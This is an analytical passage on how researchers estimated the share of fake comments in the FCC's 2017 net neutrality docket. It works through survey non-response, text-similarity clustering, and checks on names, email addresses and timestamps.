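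The bounds ignore sampling error and are usually too wide to settle an argument, since it's unlikely that every silent person falls on the same side. Still, they show how much of an estimate comes from the answers and how much from an assumption. For the FCC they depend on the response rate, as follows:

| If this share of people answered | Lowest possible share of fakes | Highest possible share of fakes |
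|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 94% |
| 20% | 5% | 87% |
| 40% | 10% | 75% |
| 60% | 14% | 62% |
| 80% | 19% | 50% |
| 100% | 24% | 37% |

These bounds also cover invented commenters, because an invented person's address counts as one that did not answer. Even in the last row, the range is 13 points wide because the people who did not recall could belong to either group.

Doubling the response rate would narrow the range much more than doubling the sample, so survey researchers spend money on following up with people who do not answer.

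### False denials and false confirmations

Some replies will be wrong. A false denial comes from someone who sent or authorised a comment but says they did not. A false confirmation comes from someone who had no part in a comment but accepts it as theirs.

Forgetting is the obvious cause of false denials, particularly for form letters, which can take a few seconds to send. CQ Roll Call's phone calls to doubtful commenters suggested that this happens. The wording of the question can also cause false denials. GAO asked whether people had submitted the comment, but someone who clicked a button on an advocacy group's website might reasonably say that the group submitted it.

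Survey answers are harder to interpret when a lead generator collected the comment. The *Journal*, as quoted by Herz, found comments from people who had "unwittingly" given permission. A person might tick a box while claiming a free film and later say, honestly, that they never commented on net neutrality. The comment is fraudulent if the text beside the box didn't mention comments, and probably not if it mentioned them clearly. The person's answer is the same in both cases, so the researcher would need to see the web page. This ambiguity affects few of the 2017 FCC fakes, because the largest lead generators had not asked anyone or had invented the responses.

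At the agency with the lowest figure in GAO's survey, 5 percent of respondents denied submitting their comments, so at most about 5 percent of genuine commenters there did so by mistake. The rate of false denials could be higher at an agency that receives more form letters.

False confirmations are harder to detect, and probably come mostly from people who agree with the comment. NAPA Net reported that some people in the fiduciary survey liked the comments they had not filed. ZNetwork reported that the *Journal* had also found comments in favour of regulation, on the websites of the FCC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, that the people named denied posting. Most of those people agreed with the comments, and the *Journal* suspected that someone had taken their names from a list of like-minded people. All of these people correctly denied filing the comments, but someone who shares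 an opinion, and may have signed several petitions about it, could easily assume that a comment was theirs.

A survey can reduce this problem by asking separately about sending the comment and agreeing with it. The form on the attorneys general's web pages did this, asking people with an opinion on net neutrality whether the comment matched or opposed their view. Researchers could also measure false confirmations by asking a few people about comments that nobody had filed in their names and counting how many claimed them.

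The correction for an imperfect flag also works for these errors, with a denial as the flag. Here f is the share of definite answers that are denials, Se is the share of impersonated people who deny the comment, and Sp is the share of genuine commenters who confirm it. At the FCC, 24 percent denied and 63 percent confirmed, so f is 24/87, or 28 percent. If a fifth of impersonated people wrongly confirm and a twentieth of genuine commenters wrongly deny, the corrected share is (0.28 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 30 percent, because the two errors largely cancel out. Wrong answers alone would have to be implausibly common to raise the FCC's figure close to the New York count.

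### Why GAO's figure is so far below the New York count

Part of the gap arises because New York counted 9.3 million comments with invented identities, and invented people cannot answer a survey. Most of these comments had an email address, but it was usually disposable, so messages to a random sample would often have gone to inboxes that nobody read.

Excluding the 9.3 million comments filed under made-up identities leaves 12.7 million of the docket's 22 million. Of these, 8.5 million used real people's identities without consent, and the other 4.2 million count as genuine. If every real person named had answered GAO correctly, 67 percent (8.5/12.7) would have denied their comments. Even a perfect survey would therefore have underestimated the true prevalence of 81 percent by 14 points.

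Denials made up 28 percent of the definite answers GAO received, 39 points below the share implied by New York's count. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, so the most likely reason is that impersonated people answered less often. New York counted 202 impersonated comments for every 100 genuine ones, but GAO received only 38 denials for every 100 confirmations. If non-response were the only cause, impersonated people would have answered at about a fifth (38/202) of the rate of genuine commenters.

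Other explanations would change that ratio. Each row below applies one assumption on its own, except the last.

| Assumption | Response rate of impersonated people as a share of genuine commenters' rate |
|---|---|
| Non-response is the only cause | 19% |
| 5% of genuine commenters wrongly denied | 15% |
| 20% of impersonated people wrongly confirmed | 26% |
| Everyone who did not recall was impersonated | 29% |
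| The sample included the 2014 docket, all of it genuine | 32% |
| The previous three assumptions together | 73% |

GAO's survey covered comments from 2013 to 2017, so it may have included the FCC's 2014 net neutrality proceeding, which drew about 3 million comments. In the podcast, the interviewer introduced the figures of 63 and 24 percent as results for net neutrality, just after Bagdoyan had mentioned both proceedings. If GAO sampled from both, genuine comments from 2014 would have made the share of fakes look lower than it was in 2017. Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* found that 76 percent of the 2014 comments were recognisable form letters, which are genuine if their senders agreed to them. It also found that the comments against that year's proposal came in bundles of about 25,000, so treating the whole docket as genuine probably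 overstates the number of genuine comments.

Assuming that everyone who did not recall commenting was impersonated also tends to inflate the estimate. Most people who never commented would probably say so, whereas a genuine commenter can easily forget a form letter after two years. The 73 percent in the last row is therefore close to the highest figure the evidence allows. A ratio between a fifth and a third seems more realistic.

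Such a low ratio is plausible in this docket. LCX's stolen records had been online for about three years by the time of GAO's survey, and some of the people in them must have abandoned their email accounts. The *Journal* also found defunct email accounts among the comments, and some of the people named had died. Genuine commenters were more likely to have entered an address they still used.

The calculation assumes that impersonated and genuine comments were equally likely to include the optional email address, because GAO could sample only comments that had one. If impersonated comments included an address more often, which is likely for names bought or stolen in bulk, then more than 67 percent of the people in the sample were impersonated and the ratio would have to be even lower.

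The *Journal*'s 818,000 identical comments provide a rough check. Suppose they came from the broadband industry's campaign, in which at least 7.8 million of 8.5 million comments were fake, and were just as fraudulent. At least 92 percent of the people named would then have been impersonated, but only 72 percent of those who answered denied the comments. If the other 28 percent all confirmed theirs, impersonated people answered at no more than 23 percent of the rate of genuine commenters, which is close to the 19 percent from GAO's survey. Some of the 28 percent may have been unsure, though, which would raise the 23 percent limit.

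The New York count also limits GAO's possible response rate at the FCC. Genuine comments were 19 percent of the docket, yet 63 percent of the people who answered GAO confirmed theirs. If the sample reflected the 2017 docket and people answered correctly, the response rate cannot have been above about 30 percent, because the sample would not have included enough genuine commenters to produce more confirmations. A much higher rate would mean that the two results conflict, or that GAO's sample came from a different mix of comments.

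The other nine agencies have no investigators' count to compare with GAO's figures. If impersonated people there answered at 19 percent of the rate of genuine commenters, as at the FCC, an agency where 5 percent denied their comments and 87 percent confirmed them would have had impersonated names on about 23 percent of the comments with email addresses. The FCC's ratio probably doesn't carry over, since it reflects one set of stolen and recycled addresses, and the 5 percent may all be people who forgot they had commented. GAO's survey results are therefore consistent with almost no impersonation in a docket or with impersonation in nearly a quarter of those comments.

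## Grouping similar texts

Analysts can compare the texts of almost every comment without contacting anyone, whereas a survey yields nothing from people who do not answer. Mass campaigns usually reuse their wording. Comments with identical or nearly identical texts form a cluster, and more than nine in ten comments in the 2017 FCC docket belong to one. Several researchers grouped that docket's texts years before New York's investigators finished their count, so analysts can check how often a copied comment turned out to be fraudulent.

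### How software finds copies

Exact matching comes first because it takes little computation. A program cleans each text by making all letters lowercase and removing punctuation, extra spaces and, where possible, the signature. It then converts the text into a hash, a short code calculated from all its characters. Identical texts always get the same code, so sorting the codes is enough to count copies. Cleaning also destroys evidence, since an odd space shared by thousands of comments can point to the software that sent them.

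Exact matching fails as soon as someone changes a word. Consider three invented comments:

- A: I urge you to repeal these rules now
- B: I urge you to repeal those rules now
- C: Please scrap this regulation at once

To measure how alike A and B are, a program can cut each into overlapping sequences of three words. A produces six: "I urge you", "urge you to", "you to repeal", "to repeal these", "repeal these rules" and "these rules now". B also produces six, and its first three are the same as A's. The Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences that appear in both comments divided by the number that appear in either:

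J = 3 / 9 = 0.33

Changing one word alters three sequences, which lowers J a lot for an eight-word comment but very little for a long one. If someone changes a word in the middle of a 100-word letter, the two versions still share 95 of their 101 distinct sequences, so J is 0.94.

Calculating J for every pair in a large docket is impractical, because 22 million comments make about 240 trillion pairs. MinHash estimates J instead. It shuffles the nine sequences from A and B, numbers them 1 to 9, and records the lowest number in each comment. If sequence 1 is one of the three that A and B share, both comments have the same lowest number. Otherwise only one comment contains it, and the lowest numbers differ. The chance of a match is therefore 3 in 9, which is the Jaccard similarity. After 100 shuffles, the share that produce a match estimates J with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

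In practice, the program shuffles with hash functions and turns every comment, however long, into a list of 100 numbers. It can then split each list into 20 blocks of five and compare two comments only if they agree on at least one whole block. Two comments with a similarity of 0.8 have a 1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)²⁰, or 99.96 percent, chance of doing so. For A and B, the chance is 8 percent. The program therefore skips nearly all the pairs that have little in common.

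Cosine similarity uses word counts instead of sequences. It multiplies the two comments' counts for each word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of counts:

cosine = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

A and B each have eight different words and share seven, so their cosine is 7 / (√8 × √8), or 0.875. Word order has no effect, so a letter with its sentences rearranged still scores 1 against the original. The analyst chooses a threshold above which two comments count as a match. A and B match at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.95.

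C asks for the same thing as A, but they have no words in common and score zero on both measures. Text embeddings can connect them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. It is learned from the contexts in which words appear, so "scrap" and "repeal" get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then finds groups of many texts with similar embeddings and leaves isolated texts as outliers. Simple embeddings average the words' lists, so adding "not" barely changes the result. Letters on opposite sides can therefore end up in the same cluster, and someone has to read a few from each cluster.

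### Pew's count and its threshold

In *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many…*, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) of Pew Research Center compared 21.7 million comments from the 2017 docket using cosine similarity and treated two as the same if they scored 0.95 or more. They also went through the 100 most common texts by hand and merged versions that differed only in spacing, capitals or signature. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique. The seven most common texts made up 38 percent of the docket, about 8.3 million comments, and six of the seven argued against the net neutrality rules.

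In Pew's worked examples, two copies of a letter barely met the threshold for a match, scoring 0.95, when one had an extra four-word opening, "Don't kill net neutrality". A copy that kept only the first of another letter's two opening sentences did not match it. A form letter that someone shortened before sending could therefore count as a unique comment.

The threshold may also explain why Pew's list of seven texts omits the most common one in the docket, the single sentence that the California student filed about 7.6 million times. Each copy ended with "Sincerely" and a name. By word counts alone, two copies with different first names and surnames score 18/20, or 0.90, which is below the threshold. Pew describes its measure as comparing characters, but word counts give 0.946 for the pair that it scored at 0.95, so the two measures probably give similar scores.

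Hand sorting would not have helped, because no single signed version was common enough. Next TV's *FFTF, Pew Spar Over FCC Net Neutrality Docket Analysis* reports that the FCC counted 7,568,949 copies of the sentence under 50,508 names and street addresses, or about 150 for each. Pew still included those copies in the 94 percent it counted as duplicates, because each name recurred. But adding the sentence to the seven texts would raise their share of the docket from 38 to about 73 percent.

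A second analysis, Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, shows how much the count of copies of a single letter depends on the matching rule. It covers 21.8 million comments, almost the same number as Pew's analysis.

| Opening words of the letter | Copies, Emprata | Copies, Pew |
|---|---|---|
| "The FCC's Open Internet Rules" | 445,658 | 2,803,359 |
| "In 2015, Chairman Tom Wheeler's" | 1,083,324 | 1,306,644 |
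| "Before leaving office" | 1,047,049 | 1,270,140 |

The first letter, which supported the rules, appeared as a form on battleforthenet.com. Pew found many slightly different versions of it, and Emprata probably counted only those closest to identical. The other two letters opposed the rules and varied much less.

### Kao and the synonym template

The data scientist Jeff Kao went further than either in *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017), a post on the technology site HackerNoon. He downloaded the more than 22 million comments filed up to late October 2017 and used hashes to reduce them to 2,955,182 distinct texts. He did not clean the comments first, because small quirks might reveal how someone had submitted them. Many of the distinct texts differed by only a few characters or a signature.

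Kao then represented each text by the average of its word embeddings and clustered the texts in two passes. The first pass removed the obvious clusters and left about 2 million texts. In the second, he clustered a sample of 100,000 and used the result to assign each remaining text to a cluster or mark it as an outlier. He ended with nearly 150 clusters and fewer than 800,000 outliers.

The largest cluster against net neutrality held 1.3 million comments. Almost none were identical, but they made the same points in the same order and in the same slightly stilted tone. Kao lined them up and found that someone had written a template with a choice of synonyms at each point, which software had filled in differently each time. He then counted the comments using a search pattern that listed the alternatives.

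A template like this needs very few ingredients. Max Weiss, in *Investigation Plan*, a proposal for research on automated comments, reconstructed one sentence from the campaign with eight slots and three options for each. The first slot, for example, could be "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". Three choices made eight times over give

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁸ = 6,561

versions of the sentence. Two such sentences in a row give 6,561², or about 43 million combinations, nearly twice the number of comments in the docket. A comment with several of them can be different every time.

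The comments still cluster because all 6,561 versions use the same 24 phrases, three for each slot, and a synonym has nearly the same embedding as the word it replaces. Averaged over a whole comment, the differences mostly cancel out, so the embeddings of the 1.3 million comments are close together. Exact matching also works if the analyst applies it to sentences instead of whole comments. If each of 1.3 million comments contains one version of an eight-slot sentence, each version appears about 200 times on average, and people writing independently would almost never produce the same long sentence twice. A language model can reword every sentence, which removes this repetition.

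Emprata counted about 1.4 million variations of what appears to be one letter. New York's investigators later found that software had worded more than a million of the broadband industry's fake comments, so Kao was right about this campaign. But synonym templates don't prove fraud in general. Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) found them on both sides, including 325,498 copies of a fill-in-the-blanks letter against the repeal. According to the paper, such a letter is legitimate if a real person chose the words and signed their real name.

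Kao also read a random sample of 1,000 of the 800,000 comments outside the clusters and found three that clearly favoured repeal. That puts support for net neutrality among them at 99.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 99.1 to 99.9. The interval is sound for these outliers, but they make up about 4 percent of the docket. Kao called them "organic", which is a reasonable assumption because bulk fakes would mostly have fallen into clusters, but nobody asked the people named whether they had written the comments.

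Ryan Singel's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reused the 800,000 comments to describe public opinion on the repeal. According to Education Week (2018), Singel noted that not all the non-unique comments were fake.

The three analyses left different numbers of comments outside any group:

| Analysis | What counts as ungrouped | Comments | Share of docket |
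|---|---|---|---|
| Emprata | Text appears only once | 1.54 million | 7% |
| Pew | No other comment scores 0.95 or more | 1.3 million | 6% |
| Kao | Text lies outside every embedding cluster | under 0.8 million | 3–4% |

The more loosely similarity is defined, the fewer distinct comments remain. None of the three figures is wrong, but a report that 94 or 96 percent of a docket is "duplicated" means little without the rule used to identify duplicates.

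### The study that the industry paid for

Emprata's client was Broadband for America, which ran the industry's comment campaign, according to Emprata's project page, *Net Neutrality Comment Analysis* (2020). Emprata found that 60 percent of all comments opposed the repeal and 39 percent supported it. After it removed 7.75 million comments with disposable email addresses, 61 percent of the rest supported repeal. Broadband for America also removed comments with foreign addresses, and told the FCC that 69.9 percent of the remaining comments, or 8,595,090, favoured repeal, according to the Benton Institute's *Survey*.

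That figure looks very different when set against New York's count. The investigators attributed more than 8.5 million fake comments to the campaign for repeal, and Emprata had found only 8,595,668 comments supporting repeal in the docket, so fewer than 100,000 of them can have been genuine. Emprata had found 13.1 million comments opposing repeal, and subtracting the 9.3 million under invented names leaves about 3.8 million. At least 97 percent of the comments that New York did not count as fake therefore opposed the repeal. The study's filters had removed fake comments opposing the repeal but left in those supporting it, which was the client's side.

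There is no sign that Emprata knew this. It warned that it could not authenticate any names or addresses, and that any conclusion would depend on which comments a reader considered real. Its text findings also hold up well. The Technology Policy Institute sorted a random sample of 220,000 comments by hand and found nearly the same split, 61 percent against and 39 percent for. But when it removed the disposable addresses, its estimate of support rose to 68 percent, so it was open to the same error of treating the comments left after one filter as genuine, even though the industry was not its client.

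### The 2014 docket

The Technology Policy Institute found that the share of form letters rose from 76 percent in the 2014 docket to 90 percent in the 2017 docket. In 2014 they were easy to spot because senders copied them word for word. About 700,000 comments in favour of the rules used a single text, and opponents used 25 different letters. Letters with rotating keywords appeared only in 2017.

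The FCC reported 3.9 million comments for the 2014 docket, but the institute could assemble only 2.5 million. If all the missing comments were form letters, the share of form letters for 2014 would be about 85 percent, and if none were, it would be 49 percent. The share rose between the two dockets on either assumption, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

Nobody has shown that anywhere near 76 percent of the 2014 comments were fraudulent. The institute did find email addresses reused for different letters and street addresses that did not exist, so some comments were suspect. But the copying came largely from ordinary campaigns.

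### From copied to fake

Pew's report appeared two weeks before the FCC's vote. The next day, the advocacy group Fight for the Future objected in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that Pew had blurred the line between legitimate advocacy and fraud. The group had campaigned for the rules and had an interest in defending letters like the one on battleforthenet.com, but its objection was a fair one about how people would read the results. Hitlin and colleagues themselves wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with filing comments in bulk.

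Weiss wrote that 96 percent of the docket had visibly come from search-and-replace techniques, but his source, Kao, had found that technique in only 1.3 million comments, about 6 percent. The other 90 percent in Weiss's figure were copies or near-copies of letters, some from fraudsters and some from real people.

Emprata's form-letter shares and New York's count allow a test for each side:

| | Against repeal | For repeal |
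|---|---|---|
| Comments | 13.1 million | 8.6 million |
| Form letters | 90% | almost 100% |
| Fraudulent, by New York's count | 71% | about 99% |

Reading every copy as a fake would have been nearly right for one side and 19 points too high for the other.

Six of Pew's seven texts opposed net neutrality and account for about 5.5 million comments. Since almost no genuine comments favoured repeal, nearly all of these must have been fake. The seventh, a letter on battleforthenet.com supporting net neutrality, was the largest at 2.8 million. The fakes New York found on that side were the student's single-sentence comments and 1.6 million comments from an unknown source. Even if every untraced comment had used this letter, 1.2 million copies would remain that nobody has shown to be fake. Grouping by text alone would not distinguish this cluster, the largest and probably the most genuine, from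 the other six.

Pew marked 94 percent of the docket's comments as copies, and New York found 81 percent fake. If all the fakes were copies, the flag had a sensitivity of 1, but it left only about 1.3 million of the 4.2 million genuine comments unmarked, a specificity of 0.31. With so few genuine comments to miscount, the overcount was only 13 points, which makes the flag look better than it is. Applying the same error rates to the 2014 docket, where 76 percent of comments were copies, gives a prevalence of (0.76 + 0.31 − 1) / 0.31, or 23 percent. With a specificity of 0.24 the estimate is zero, and with 0.5 it is 52 percent. The copied share of a docket is almost no use for estimating fraud unless the analyst knows how many genuine people were sending letters.

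On most dockets that number is very high. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* covers about 58 million comments on proposed rules that agencies posted to Regulations.gov between 2005 and 2020, but not the FCC docket. Judge-Lord's software searched each pair of comments for shared sequences of ten words, and treated any sequence that appeared in 100 or more comments as the sign of a mass campaign. Research assistants then read at least one comment from each group of comments that shared such a sequence and helped identify the organisation behind the group.

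Campaigns targeted only 816 of more than 42,000 dockets that were open for comment, but those dockets received 99 percent of all comments, and nearly all of these were form letters. Treating copies as fakes would therefore classify almost the entire federal comment record as fraudulent. But Judge-Lord found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 percent of comments. The detailed results give 75 percent, or 43.9 million comments, and the chapter does not explain the difference. Ten organisations accounted for 44 percent, and nine of them were environmental groups that often lobby together, such as the Sierra Club.

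Campaigns that faked public support for a business interest were rare and usually responded to a larger campaign by public interest groups. In one, a man sent hundreds of thousands of letters to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management on USB drives without disclosing whom he worked for. The letters resembled press releases from the oil industry's main trade association.

Judge-Lord traced comments to the organisations behind them but did not ask the people named whether they had signed. A fake comment that copied the Sierra Club's letter would count as the Sierra Club's. The roughly 900,000 fake comments that the marketing firm LCX sent to two of the agencies in the data would be less than 2 percent of the 58 million, but that figure covers only the fakes investigators found. GAO's survey also does not rule out fraud inside campaigns that look ordinary.

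Small traces in comments can help distinguish real letter-writers from software. Seddon (2021), in *E-Rulemaking & Democracy*, grouped the comments on the FCC's 2016 broadband privacy proposal with a method similar to Kao's and found that 98 percent were mass comments. Five copies of the most common letter began with the words "Suggested Comment Language", and two of those ended with a placeholder that the senders had forgotten to replace. Seddon took this as clear evidence that people, not bots, had sent the letters. The slips suggest that a few people pasted the text by hand, but they are weak evidence that people sent the other 60,000 or so copies, and they don't show whether those copies carried the right names.

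Clustering can also group comments that nobody copied. Customers of the payday lender Axcess Financial wrote comments by hand in its shops, and the company uploaded them to a consumer-finance docket. Judge-Lord's software matched them because the scanned pages had the same printed header and footer. The match correctly linked the comments to their organiser, but the customers had chosen their own words.

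The method also misses fakes with distinct texts. A person who writes 50 different comments under 50 neighbours' names leaves no cluster, and someone who files 99 copies of a letter stays below Judge-Lord's cut-off. Analysts can lower the cut-off, but short comments can match by chance. Seddon allowed a text to appear twice before calling it a form letter, so that two strangers who both wrote "this sucks" would not count as a campaign. There is no good estimate of how many fraudulent comments are in the outliers of any docket, because researchers tend to treat the outliers as genuine.

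### Clusters as groups to sample

Clusters are most useful for guiding an investigation. In Kao's analysis, the 20 largest campaigns contained more than 17 million of the FCC comments, and the 300 largest contained more than 21 million. By reading one letter from each of the 300, a person could learn the content of about 95 percent of the docket in a day. The wording can also suggest whom to ask about a campaign. Pew traced three of the texts against net neutrality, which together had almost 2.4 million copies, to the website of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. It cautioned that a third party could have taken the text from the site and sent it. The sender's records can show whether that happened.

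Clusters also make surveys more efficient, because comments in the same cluster usually came from the same campaign and tend to be alike. Instead of sampling the whole docket at random, researchers can sample each cluster separately and weight the results by size. Suppose an invented docket has 100,000 comments, and 100 people from each group answer, all correctly:

| Group | Comments | Answers | Denials | Estimated fakes |
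|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 60,000 | 100 | 90 | 54,000 |
| Second letter | 30,000 | 100 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Outside both clusters | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The estimated prevalence is 56,500 in 100,000, or 56.5 percent. If w is a group's share of the docket, p its share of denials and n its number of answers, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √Σ(w² × p × (1 − p) / n)

which comes to 3.8 percentage points here. A simple random sample of 300 answers would have a margin of 5.6 points, and matching 3.8 would take about 650 answers. The table also shows where the fraud is, which the overall figure does not.

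Sampling by cluster also reduces non-response bias. Suppose impersonated people answer at a fifth of the rate of genuine commenters, roughly what GAO's FCC results imply. In a sample of all the real people named in the 2017 docket, 67 percent of whom were impersonated, only 29 percent of the answers would be denials, an error of 38 points. In a cluster where 92 percent were impersonated, 70 percent of the answers would be denials, an error of 22 points. In a cluster where 99 percent were impersonated, the error would be about 4 points.

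The surveys in 2017 suggest that such lopsided groups are common. The *Wall Street Journal*'s set of 818,000 identical comments, which most respondents denied sending, is almost certainly the fifth text on Pew's list, with 818,832 copies. Startup Policy Lab sent a larger survey to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. According to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said…* (2017), 88 percent of respondents listed on comments for repeal denied sending them, compared with 4 percent of those listed on comments against it.

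## Checking names, addresses and timestamps

Analysts cannot tell from the text alone whether two copies of a letter came from two people or from one person using two names, but they can also examine the details filed with each comment. In the 2017 FCC docket, these were a name, a postal address and a filing time, plus an email address on about 90 percent of comments.

### What comes with a comment

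| Detail | Who could see it for the 2017 docket | What analysts look for |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Anyone | Joke names, repeats, dead people |
| Postal address | Anyone | Streets that do not exist, people missing from voter rolls |
| Email address (optional) | Anyone | Disposable or repeated addresses, matches with leaked databases |
| Filing time | Anyone | Thousands of comments in one second, names in alphabetical order |
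| Spreadsheet upload and the account that sent it | Journalists, after records requests | Who filed a batch |
| Internet address and browser details | New York's investigators, and a newspaper after a lawsuit | Many comments from one computer |

The FCC (2018) told two senators that it had no procedure for validating names or email addresses. It knew a commenter's nationality only if the commenter chose to state it.

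Hitlin and colleagues at Pew Research Center reported that only 3 percent of comments had definitely gone through email validation. Even that figure may be too high. The FCC's list of fields describes "email confirmation" as a box that filers could tick to receive a confirmation message, so the 3 percent may just be the people who asked for one.

### Names and postal addresses

Joke names hardly affect the estimated prevalence of fraud. Pew found about 22,000 comments from "Net Neutrality" and 7,470 from "The Internet". The 15 most common names, which include several real ones such as John Smith, account for about 66,000 comments, or 0.3 percent of the docket. Some people seem to have misread the form, since 2,439 comments gave the docket number, "17-108", as the name.

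Counting repeats of a name and address together works better than counting names alone, because it separates one John Smith from another. It exposes carelessly invented identities like the California student's. It misses a fraudster who uses each identity once and flags honest people who comment several times.

An analyst can also check whether the street exists in the city given. This catches invented addresses but not stolen ones, and it wrongly flags people who mistype their address or live in a new building. Mapping the addresses seems to help less. The Technology Policy Institute plotted the comments with disposable email addresses and found them spread across cities in no particular pattern.

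A commenter who is missing from the voter roll may be invented, but may also be a teenager, a foreigner, or someone who has moved or never registered. All of these people are allowed to comment. The analyst therefore needs to know how often genuine commenters match the roll. If 70 percent of them match and only 35 percent of a suspect batch does, about half the batch is invented. Comments filed under stolen identities can pass this test, because the names and addresses belong to real people, some of them registered voters.

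Death records can show that an individual comment is fraudulent if the person named on it died before it was filed. BuzzFeed News reported that a comment appeared in the 2017 docket under the name of Annie Reeves, who had died more than a year earlier. Another comment had appeared in her name, also after her death, in a 2016 FCC proceeding on cable boxes. But few impersonated people are dead, so this check directly finds only a small fraction of the fakes.

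The share of dead people in a batch can still indicate how much of it someone copied from an old list. About 1 percent of American adults die each year. If a list was t years old when a fraudster used it, and a share q of the batch came from it, the share of dead commenters should be roughly

d = 0.01 × t × q

Suppose a batch of 100,000 comments includes the names of 1,000 people who died before it was filed, and some of the names were copied from a two-year-old list. If about 1% of the people on the list die each year, about 2% would have died by the time the batch was filed. Only 1% of the names in the batch belong to dead people, so about half the batch came from the list. This estimate is rough, since the analyst has to guess the list's age and older people die at higher rates. Some matches may also be false, because comments do not include birth dates and a son can have his dead father's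 name and address.

### Disposable and repeated email addresses

Pew's best-known figure is that 57 percent of the comments used either a temporary email address or one that also appeared on another comment. More than 8 million used temporary addresses. Pew identified these by checking their domains against a list that included pornhub.com and the ten domains offered by FakeMailGenerator.com. It could not spot addresses from services such as 10minutemail.com, which use random domains.

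The Technology Policy Institute, which called the site fakeemailgenerator.com, found about 900,000 comments for each of the ten domains. People choosing an address by hand would probably favour some domains over others, so the even split suggests that software picked them at random. The institute's total of 9 million is well above the 7.75 million that the consulting firm Emprata found. Emprata's figure is probably more accurate, because New York later attributed 7.7 million comments to the student.

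Disposable email addresses led analysts to most of the invented commenters in the FCC docket. They were almost no help with the 8.5 million impersonated comments, because lead generators had real people's addresses to use. The check also flags some honest commenters, who had good reason to give a throwaway address because the FCC's form warned that everything they entered would be public.

Repeated addresses are more ambiguous. Subtracting the temporary addresses from Pew's 57 percent leaves at most about 4.4 million comments with an ordinary address that appeared more than once. Spouses may share an account, and a keen supporter may sign letters on several websites. If a marketing firm uses the identity of someone who also comments herself, she appears twice, and one of the comments is genuine. Other repeated addresses are plainly placeholders. The most common address, example@example.com,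 appeared on 7,513 comments, and john_oliver@yahoo.com appeared on 1,002.

New York's count limits how accurate Pew's 57 percent can be as a measure of fraud. That percentage is about 12.5 million comments, and New York's count implies about 17.8 million fakes and 4.2 million others in the docket. If every comment Pew marked was fake, the check found 70 percent of the fakes and marked no genuine comments. If the marked comments included all 4.2 million others, it found 47 percent of the fakes and wrongly marked every genuine comment. The totals are consistent with both cases and everything between them. To measure the error rates, someone would have to compare Pew's marks with the state's findings comment by comment.

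Readers often took the figure to mean that the information was false. *Opinion and Order* (Schofield, 2020), a federal court ruling, cited Pew as reporting that 57 percent of the comments "included false or misleading personal information". Pew had written that many submissions "seemed to" include it. An address shared by two comments can still be real.

### The Russian addresses

Shields's *Net-neutrality comments fishy* (2017) reported Emprata's finding that 1.74 million comments had foreign addresses, including 444,938 with Russian addresses and nearly as many with German ones. All but 25 of the comments in those two groups opposed the repeal. After Pai mentioned half a million comments from "Russian e-mail addresses" in December 2018, several headlines said he had confirmed Russian interference. Techdirt's *There's No Evidence Russia Was Behind Fake Net Neutrality Comments* (2018) pointed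 out that he had not, and that anyone could have typed a Russian address into the form. Emprata's chief executive told Shields that the data could not show where the comments came from.

The addresses may not have been Russian email addresses. Fortune reported that almost all of the 1.3 million Russian, German and French comments flagged by a watchdog group used the same few email domains, including Hurra.de. If these were largely the same comments, "Russian" probably described the postal address. The three countries would then account for roughly equal numbers of comments, which is easier to explain by software than by public interest in an American rule.

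The near-unanimity of the roughly 880,000 Russian and German comments is also suspicious. Among the comments that Kao called organic, about 3 in 1,000 favoured repeal. At that rate, some 2,600 of the Russian and German comments would have favoured it, but only 25 did.

Together, these signs support New York's decision to count as fake the 1.6 million comments from an unknown source, many of which had foreign addresses. But a foreign address on a single comment is not evidence of fraud.

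### Thousands of comments in one second

On more than 100 occasions, 25,000 or more comments entered the docket in the same second. Pew listed the nine seconds with more than 75,000:

| Date and time (EDT) | Comments | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 2:57:15 pm | 475,482 | Against |
| 17 July, 4:53:08 pm | 129,281 | Against |
| 17 July, 4:39:21 pm | 90,673 | Against |
| 28 May, 8:23:51 pm | 90,458 | For |
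| 24 May, 7:18:04 pm | 86,237 | For |
| 18 May, 8:34:00 pm | 86,237 | For |
| 24 May, 7:09:20 pm | 81,837 | For |
| 18 May, 8:53:00 pm | 80,479 | For |
| 23 May, 6:12:57 pm | 76,512 | For |

People typing into a form cannot produce bursts like these. On 12 July, the busiest day, the docket received 1.4 million comments, an average of 16 a second. Pew was surely right to conclude that the simultaneous comments were probably automated.

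Automated submission was lawful, however. Fight for the Future objected that the 19 July burst came from a spreadsheet of comments collected through battleforthenet.com. The group said the senders had used the bulk-upload option the FCC encouraged, and it would have given Pew the records if asked. On this account, the shared timestamp shows when the FCC's system took in the file, not when 475,000 people signed.

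Rainie replied for Pew in *Our Response to Concerns Raised About Our Analysis*. Pew corrected two errors the group had pointed out: the number of comments in the 2014 docket and a claim that John Oliver had promoted the letter. It did not change the timing analysis, and said it had made no claims in the report about which comments were legitimate.

New York's count provides a test of the objection. The three largest bursts, 695,436 comments, were variations of the battleforthenet.com letter, and nobody has shown that those were fake. The other six, 501,760 comments, favoured repeal, as did the industry campaign, and about 99 percent of the comments for repeal were fraudulent. An analyst who treated all nine bursts as fraud would have been right about roughly 42 percent of the comments and probably wrong about the rest. Fight for the Future was right that bursts do not separate fraud from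 advocacy. But using the FCC's approved route does not prove consent. The political consultancy Media Bridge openly used it to upload about 1.9 million comments, at least 1.5 million of them with identities from LCX.

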